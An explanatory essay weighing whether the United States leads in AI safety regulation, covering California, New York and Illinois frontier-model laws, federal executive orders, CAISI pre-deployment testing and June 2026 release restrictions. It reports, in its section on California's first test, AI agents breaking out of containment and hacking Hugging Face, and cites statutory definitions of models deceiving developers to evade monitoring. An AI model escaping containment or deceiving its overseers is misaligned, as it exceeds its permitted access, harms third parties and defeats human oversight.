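# Does the United States Lead in AI Safety Regulation, and Who Shapes Its Policy?

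## What AI safety regulation is and what leading in it could mean

AI safety regulation is the set of laws, government orders and official standards that aim to keep the most capable artificial intelligence systems from causing severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with little human direction, or escaping their developer's control. Governments began to write these rules in 2023, the year after the release of ChatGPT, and by 2026 the European Union and several American states had passed some. Many of the companies that build such systems are American, so American rules matter well beyond the United States. People disagree about whether the country leads the world in these rules. Some of that disagreement is about facts, and a good deal of it comes from different ideas of what leading means.

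### What falls inside the subject

AI safety regulation applies to the model itself and to the company that trained it, usually before anything has gone wrong. Most law about AI concerns other matters. Privacy statutes govern what a company may do with personal data, and discrimination law covers employers who screen applicants with software. Copyright holders had brought more than 70 lawsuits over the use of their work as training material by the end of 2025, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) likewise separates state bills on frontier AI from those on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. These other rules mostly apply to a particular use of AI and to harm to an identifiable person, such as a rejected applicant or a child who talks to a chatbot.

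AI safety regulation overlaps with other AI regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington that runs to June 2026, contrasts the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models with American frontier bills. The EU code covers dangerous weapons and cyberattacks, but also large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which the American bills leave out. Counting every law that mentions AI will therefore rank countries differently from counting only the laws on catastrophic harm, which is the relevant count here.

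### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators need a more exact definition, so they usually set a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation above which the law applies. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The EU places its heaviest duties on models above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

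A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. It typically sets out which capabilities the developer considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what safeguards it will then apply.

AI safety laws address catastrophic risks, which each law defines differently. In California, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a thousand separate frauds that each cost a family its savings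 would not count, however large the total. The law firm Goodwin (2025) contrasts this focus on catastrophic risk with worries about misinformation and privacy.

Incident reporting is a duty to tell a public authority about serious harm or near misses within a fixed time. California allows 15 days from discovery, but only 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report can be required even when nobody has been hurt. One example is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

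In a third-party audit, an independent body checks a developer's safety practices. Opinion is sharply divided over whether to require such audits. California requires developers only to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, while the bill that Illinois approved in 2026 requires audits, according to CSIS. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the EU code, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework". Industry representatives replied that the code's provision on outside evaluation went further than the EU's statute.

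### How lawmakers measure a model

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give reasons for regulating AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, even though computation itself is harmless. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and outsiders such as data-centre operators can in principle check it. More computation also costs more, so the burden of regulation falls on companies that can afford it.

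The usual approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training computation, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of words or other data on which the model trains). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Each token first passes forward through the network to produce a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust every parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more.

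Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, which is close to the short formula's result. The model's training compute is therefore about four times the European threshold and less than half the Californian one.

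Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these N should include only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10²⁴. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers, accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. It also lets companies calculate the figure from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

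A bigger difficulty is that the link between training computation and capability has weakened. Better methods get more capability from each operation, and newer models gain much of their reasoning ability from computation they use while answering, which training thresholds don't count. Erben and colleagues recommend regularly updated thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. On that view, a model just below the threshold may still be dangerous.

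### Who can make the rules in the United States

Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate, passes statutes, which normally need the president's signature. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, an effect called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, describes two forms. A federal statute or regulation can name the state laws it displaces, or courts can infer displacement from its structure and purpose, for example because a company could not obey both the federal and state rules.

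States can regulate AI without permission from Congress because they have a general power to legislate for public health, safety and welfare. Their laws stand until federal law displaces them or a court strikes them down. This is why California could regulate frontier developers while Congress was still debating.

Federal agencies carry out statutes and can bind companies only as far as those statutes allow. Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026, so agencies have relied on older powers, such as export controls, and on voluntary agreements with developers.

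The president directs those agencies, often through executive orders. An order can have the force of law, but it must draw on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, according to Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021). Without such authority, an order cannot create a new licensing system for AI companies. An order also cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024).

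Orders are also easy to undo, because any later president can revoke them with a signature. The same paper traces one small rule, which required federal contractors to tell their employees they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush introduced it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. By contrast, a president who wants to repeal a statute needs both houses of Congress to pass another one. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety lasted about fifteen months before Donald Trump revoked it.

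An executive order ordinarily cannot preempt state law. Bullock (2025) makes this point in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, about the order on state AI laws that Trump signed in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and told agencies to look for federal grants they could withhold from states that had them, but the state laws stayed in force.

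### Seven senses of leading

The simplest sense of leading is acting first. The California governor's office called S.B. 53 "first-in-the-nation" frontier safety legislation in a press release quoted by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The claim compares California with other American states, and the EU had enacted its AI Act more than a year earlier.

Leading could also mean binding developers most strictly. How strict a rule is depends on how much it makes a company do that it would not have done anyway, and on what happens if the company refuses. Only rules in force count. According to CSIS, California's S.B. 1047 of 2024 went further than the EU's AI Act in several respects, but the governor vetoed it.

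A country could also lead by covering the most models and risks. Breadth and strictness need separate scores because strict rules can apply to very few models. CSIS judges that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and harms than any American state law.

Leading could also mean enforcing the rules more actively. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone under them until a year later. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fair comparison of enforcement would count investigations opened and penalties imposed, not just the maximum fine.

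Some people use "leading" to mean having the most capacity to test AI models. Pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its public release, requires expert staff and access to unreleased systems. By mid-2026, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. This sense of leading depends less on law than any other, because a government could employ the best testers in the world and still have no power to stop a release that alarmed them.

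Leadership in the sense of being copied by others is hard to establish. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to other countries, but CSIS doubts that AI regulation is an example. The computation threshold in Biden's order became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, and many of the same experts and companies took part on both sides of the Atlantic, so similar rules may have developed together. The threshold is still the reference point for most state bills, although the order is no longer in effect.

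Last, a country may lead by having the safest developers, whether or not its laws made them safer. But the safest developers may still not be very safe. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to dangers such as bioterrorism. A separate tracker of companies' safety promises gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

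The United States can lead in one sense and trail in another. Illinois is stricter than the EU on audits because it requires outside ones, whereas the EU code lets a developer skip the outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find suitable experts. But the California and New York laws trail the EU on coverage. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking around fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, above the EU's upper threshold but below the one in those two state laws. The count is rough because developers seldom publish their training computation, and some of those models may be above the higher threshold.

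### Outline of events, 2023 to 2026

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit that November. Leading companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. The EU enacted its AI Act that June, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 that September.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That summer, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed S.B. 53 in September. In December, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, and New York enacted the RAISE Act.

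The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026, and Anthropic gave its Mythos model a restricted release in April. A federal order on voluntary pre-deployment testing followed in June, as did a bipartisan House draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The EU's power to fine developers took effect on 2 August. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By early December, Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI, and Democrats were about to take control of both houses.

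## The case that American states lead

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, so its binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois. Each state has enacted a law for developers of the most capable models, and the three laws share most of their wording. The best argument that they lead the world is that they are specific. The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm, but its duties for frontier developers are broad, and CSIS notes that the detailed measures are in a voluntary code of practice. The state statutes themselves list ten subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover, set reporting deadlines in hours and fines in dollars, and, in Illinois, require a yearly outside audit.

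### S.B. 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt was much tougher than anything now in force. In 2024 the legislature passed S.B. 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required a developer, among other things, to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a covered model down completely and promptly before it began training the model. The shutdown duty applied to models that a company directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), so the company would not have had to switch off copies that other people had downloaded.

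The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million. It also covered some fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further, if the extra training cost at least $10 million. Developers would have had to report incidents within 72 hours and, according to CIO Dive, submit a statement of compliance to the state's attorney general. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to know who their customers were. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen all this. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

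Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computation, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. It warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system. A large model that suggested recipes would have faced the same strict standards as one that helped run a power station.

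These objections conflict, since the first is a reason to cover more models and the second a reason to leave harmless uses alone. Newsom still wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it rested on evidence. He also commissioned experts to write a report on frontier AI policy, which came out in June 2025 and focused mainly on transparency.

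Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed S.B. 53, also by Wiener. The new law kept the 10²⁶ threshold that he had criticised and added a revenue test, which narrows its reach further. It dropped the shutdown duty, the state board and the obligations on computing providers. This suggests that he had objected more to how much the vetoed bill required of developers than to the way it determined which models were covered.

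### California's S.B. 53

The law defines two classes of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

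S.B. 53 imposes some duties on smaller frontier developers, although CSIS describes it as covering only large ones. The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, requires smaller developers to publish a basic transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the attorney general could not use it to fine a start-up with a huge model and little revenue that broke the law by hiding an incident.

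Large developers must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. Among its ten subjects are:

- how the company decides that a capability has become dangerous, and what safeguards it then applies
- how it uses outside evaluators
- how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft
- how it manages risks from models that it uses only internally, including a model that gets around the company's oversight

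The company must review the framework every year and publicly explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card, a document developers already tend to publish with new models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

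The law's force comes from requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The legislature acknowledged in the statute that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. A company might promise in its framework that, before release, it will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. Before 2026, a company that skipped the test risked mainly embarrassment. Now the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation.

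*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this design as an answer to a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. S.B. 53 lets companies design the safeguards, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and future legislators can use.

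S.B. 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a manager. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

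The weakness of S.B. 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" seems too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of S.B. 53. But neither law protects an engineer outside the risk team who reports a danger that doesn't break any rule.

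S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin reports. CSIS gives the date as 1 January 2027, but that is when the state's own first annual reports are due.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

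The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original version and replaces it with one that mostly follows California's. The thresholds are the same, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The wording differs slightly, in that a California framework must describe how a developer "approaches" each subject, while a New York one must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A determined regulator might read New York's wording as stricter.

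New York's act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services that will be able to write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could therefore tighten some of the state's rules without another vote by the legislature. In California, a state department only recommends changes to the law's main definitions, and the legislature has to pass them.

Developers in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe one has happened, compared with 15 days in California. New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies its main owners and contacts, and requires it to pay a share of the office's costs. The act doesn't make the filing depend on whether the model is safe, so the requirement only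 loosely resembles a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company it applies to.

For more serious breaches, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state is behind California on whistleblowers because the final act has no section on them.

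### The audit duty in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois S.B. 315 on 6 July 2026. The law again uses California's definitions and thresholds but adds an annual independent audit, which no other American jurisdiction required. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other two states.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of large frontier developers from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, if that is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety and can see unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets,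 the company may insist that the auditor read documents on the company's premises and take no notes away.

The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

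The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. If the company promised to test for biological weapons and never ran the test, the auditor should find out. But the act does not require the auditor to object if the company set the danger level for that test so high that no model will ever reach it. The audit still provides a check that California and New York lack. In those states, officials may learn that a company has ignored its framework only if an employee tells them or something goes visibly wrong.

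Illinois also protects whistleblowers more widely than California. It copies California's section on covered employees, then amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect anyone in the company who reports a violation of the new law in good faith. It also keeps companies from using weaker federal rules to avoid the audit. All three states let a company meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois accepts only a standard that requires comparable audits.

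The enacted texts differ as follows. (CSIS gives 15 days as the usual reporting deadline in Illinois, but the act as passed allows 72 hours.)

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
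| Deadline when death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine for main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
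| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

In each state only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties.

### Three laws as one national standard

In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), Joseph Dunne, a research professor at George Washington University, makes the most ambitious case for the states. He thinks the three laws were probably coordinated on purpose. On his reading, California supplies the transparency rules, New York adds incident reporting with an oversight office, and Illinois adds the audit. He sees the laws as a single coherent regime because they share their scope, definitions and core duties.

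Dunne gives two reasons why this regime may shape national policy. First, the three states have large economies, so many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere rather than run a separate system for each market. Global companies did much the same with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Second, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would turn the states' template into federal law while overriding other state rules.

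There is good evidence that the three acts share a template. All three define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented his state's law as a blueprint for others when he signed it. CSIS reports that key state legislators have coordinated their work, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three states. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies on compliance, still see Illinois as adding to a patchwork. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet all the usual deadlines, but it must still deal with different offices, forms and fees.

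The state laws overlap more than Dunne's division of labour between them suggests. California required incident reports before New York enacted its law, and all three states require frameworks. New York and Illinois mostly repeat California's law, and their largest addition is the audit.

His prediction about national reach is more convincing, and the GDPR comparison may even understate it. Under the GDPR, a company could in principle treat European customers' data differently from everyone else's. A frontier developer usually trains one model and sells it across the country, so a safety test done for California covers the same model that people use in Ohio. People in Ohio can also read any framework posted on a public website. But a standard can reach the whole country and still demand little, and Congress could replace it with a weaker one.

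Bills in other states follow the template to varying degrees. Massachusetts S. 2630 uses California's computation and revenue tests and its 15-day deadline. Michigan H.B. 4668 would instead cover companies that spent more than $5 million on computation for a model and over $100 million on such models in the previous 12 months. It would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. In June 2026 CSIS described both bills as at earlier stages than the Illinois bill, and Michigan's was not close to final approval. If Michigan passed its bill unchanged, companies would have good reason to complain about a patchwork of state rules.

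### How much the laws reach

The three laws apply to very few companies. Epoch AI's rough count for May 2026 included only three models above 10²⁶ operations, Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. The true number was probably higher, but still small. The California legislature chose this narrow scope because it wanted to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, and it conceded in the statute that smaller companies' models might one day need a law of their own. That choice is reasonable if the worst dangers appear first in the largest models, but poor if cheaper models catch up quickly, which Newsom worried about in 2024.

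The definition of catastrophe is narrow. A cyberattack by an AI system that injures 40 people and causes $900 million of damage falls below both the 50-person and the $1 billion thresholds. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the damage total, however large, and the definition also excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form. Since a framework has to deal only with catastrophic risks, a developer can comply in full without a plan for anything smaller.

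The most serious objection is that the states hold developers to standards that the developers write themselves. None of the three acts sets a minimum level of safety or gives officials the power to stop a release. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that S.B. 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The acts may also encourage companies to make vague promises, since a company can be fined for breaking a promise and precise ones are easier to break. New York's requirement for detail could counter this if the state's new office enforces it.

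The fines are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the highest fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois would be $3 million, while the EU's cap of 3% of turnover would allow $300 million. A state could allege several violations at once, but it would need a hundred at the maximum fine to reach the same sum.

Defenders of the laws can fairly answer that the alternative was no binding law. A stricter bill had already failed in California, and a modest binding duty does more than a stronger one that never takes effect. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That is a fair description of their ambition, since their main purpose is to find out what companies are doing.

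### The first test in California

By that measure, California's S.B. 53 did badly in its first big test. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their containment environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

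The wording of the statute shows how that could happen, because an alarming break-in at another company can fit none of its four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of or tampering with model weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured. The third kind requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has very high thresholds. The fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

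Wiener told Pho that California should have kept his original, broader approach. The later laws in New York and Illinois would not have closed the gap, because they use the same four definitions and their 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that must be reported. Even Ziosi, who regards S.B. 53 as a critical first step, wants California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

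California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports the allegation of deceptive safety claims.

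The lawsuit supports the case that states lead, since a state has taken one of the world's largest AI developers to court over the safety of its models. It is weaker evidence that the new frontier laws matter. S.B. 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but public nuisance is a centuries-old doctrine that a state can use without any AI statute.

It is otherwise hard to judge how well incident reporting has worked, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature its first anonymised summary on 1 January 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

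## The case that the federal government leads by testing models and controlling their release

The state laws let officials fine developers but don't let anyone stop a release. The federal government has come much closer to having that power. In June 2026, without any new law from Congress, federal officials made Anthropic take two models offline and got OpenAI to limit the launch of a third. The case that the federal government leads rests on this practical power, which it has partly because so many leading developers are American. But much of this power depends on requests, secret criteria and orders that the next president could revoke.

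### Biden's reporting duty

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which created the first federal duty aimed at frontier models. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. A company training a covered model had to tell the government about the training, its protections against theft and who held the model's weights. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

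Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

None of this required a company to wait for permission to release a model, even after reporting an alarming test result. The benefit was that officials would know about the result. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register (2025), which directed agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo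 whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The government's testing body survived the change of president. The Commerce Department had founded the AI Safety Institute after Biden's order, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before their release.

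In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The centre took on the job of defending American companies against foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. It still tested models for dangerous abilities related to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came later.

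A statute can't supply what these agreements provide, which is regular practice at testing unreleased models. But a developer is free to refuse one.

### Mythos and the change of policy

The White House spent 2025 removing rules, and in December it issued an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but let only selected organisations use it. The company considered the model too great a threat to cybersecurity to release publicly, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, from the newsletter binarybreakaway (2026).

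Anthropic made that decision itself. No federal law would have stopped another company from immediately selling an equally capable model, so officials had good reason to want a process that did not depend on the developer's caution.

Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) reports that Mythos partly inspired an order that Trump backed away from in May. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order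 allows 30. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

CAISI was already testing frontier models before deployment when the June order was issued. With the order, the president put his own authority behind early access and brought in the intelligence agencies. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with such testing, which overlooks CAISI's earlier work.

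### What Order 14409 makes voluntary

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives orders to federal agencies and invites developers to cooperate. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks.

One was to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The order sets no compute threshold, so a small model that was unusually good at breaking into computers could qualify. This avoids one of Governor Newsom's objections to S.B. 1047. But the process measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was not good at hacking, although Biden's order and the state laws both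 deal with biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order in a series on AI and cybersecurity, which is a more accurate label than "AI safety order".

The other task was to design a framework that developers could join if they wished. A participating developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered
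- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The purpose is to give defenders a head start. A power company with early access could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software before criminals get it. The order separately tells the Department of Homeland Security to help defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute fixes. Companies' participation is also voluntary.

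The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. It sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public's. A developer could give the government 30 days with the model and the partners one day, then release it to everyone and still comply with the order.

A developer can also decline to take part. The order contains no penalty for refusing, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer means only that the section creates no licensing power. An agency can still use a power that Congress has already given it. Section 5 expressly preserves such powers, and the Commerce Department used one within weeks.

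### Two interventions in June

In mid-June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, sent Anthropic a directive that forced it to take its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Gao (2026) reports this in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Gao also reports that at the end of the month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one.

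American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, even when that person is in the United States. A company that serves the public online can't easily check every user's nationality. If the directive restricted access by foreigners, withdrawing the models from everyone, including Americans, may have been the only practical way to comply.

The GPT-5.6 case shows a different kind of power, because OpenAI followed a request that had no published procedure. The voluntary framework was not due until August. Pompilio notes that Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the June order "AI Governance by Phone Call", which describes the GPT-5.6 case even better.

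Together these are the best evidence that the federal government leads. In June, the European Commission was still waiting for its power to fine developers of general-purpose models, while American officials had already changed what two of the world's most important AI companies could sell. The effect was temporary, since both companies had newer models on general release by November. It is also hard to say whether the delays made anyone safer, because outsiders cannot see what the government learned from them.

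### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and the threshold for covered models are classified. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not classified, but the White House chose not to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

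Representatives of more than ten companies discussed the framework at the White House the next day. Gao reports that they were still considering whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so calling it "final" seems premature. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick were leading the administration's work together, with no single office in charge.

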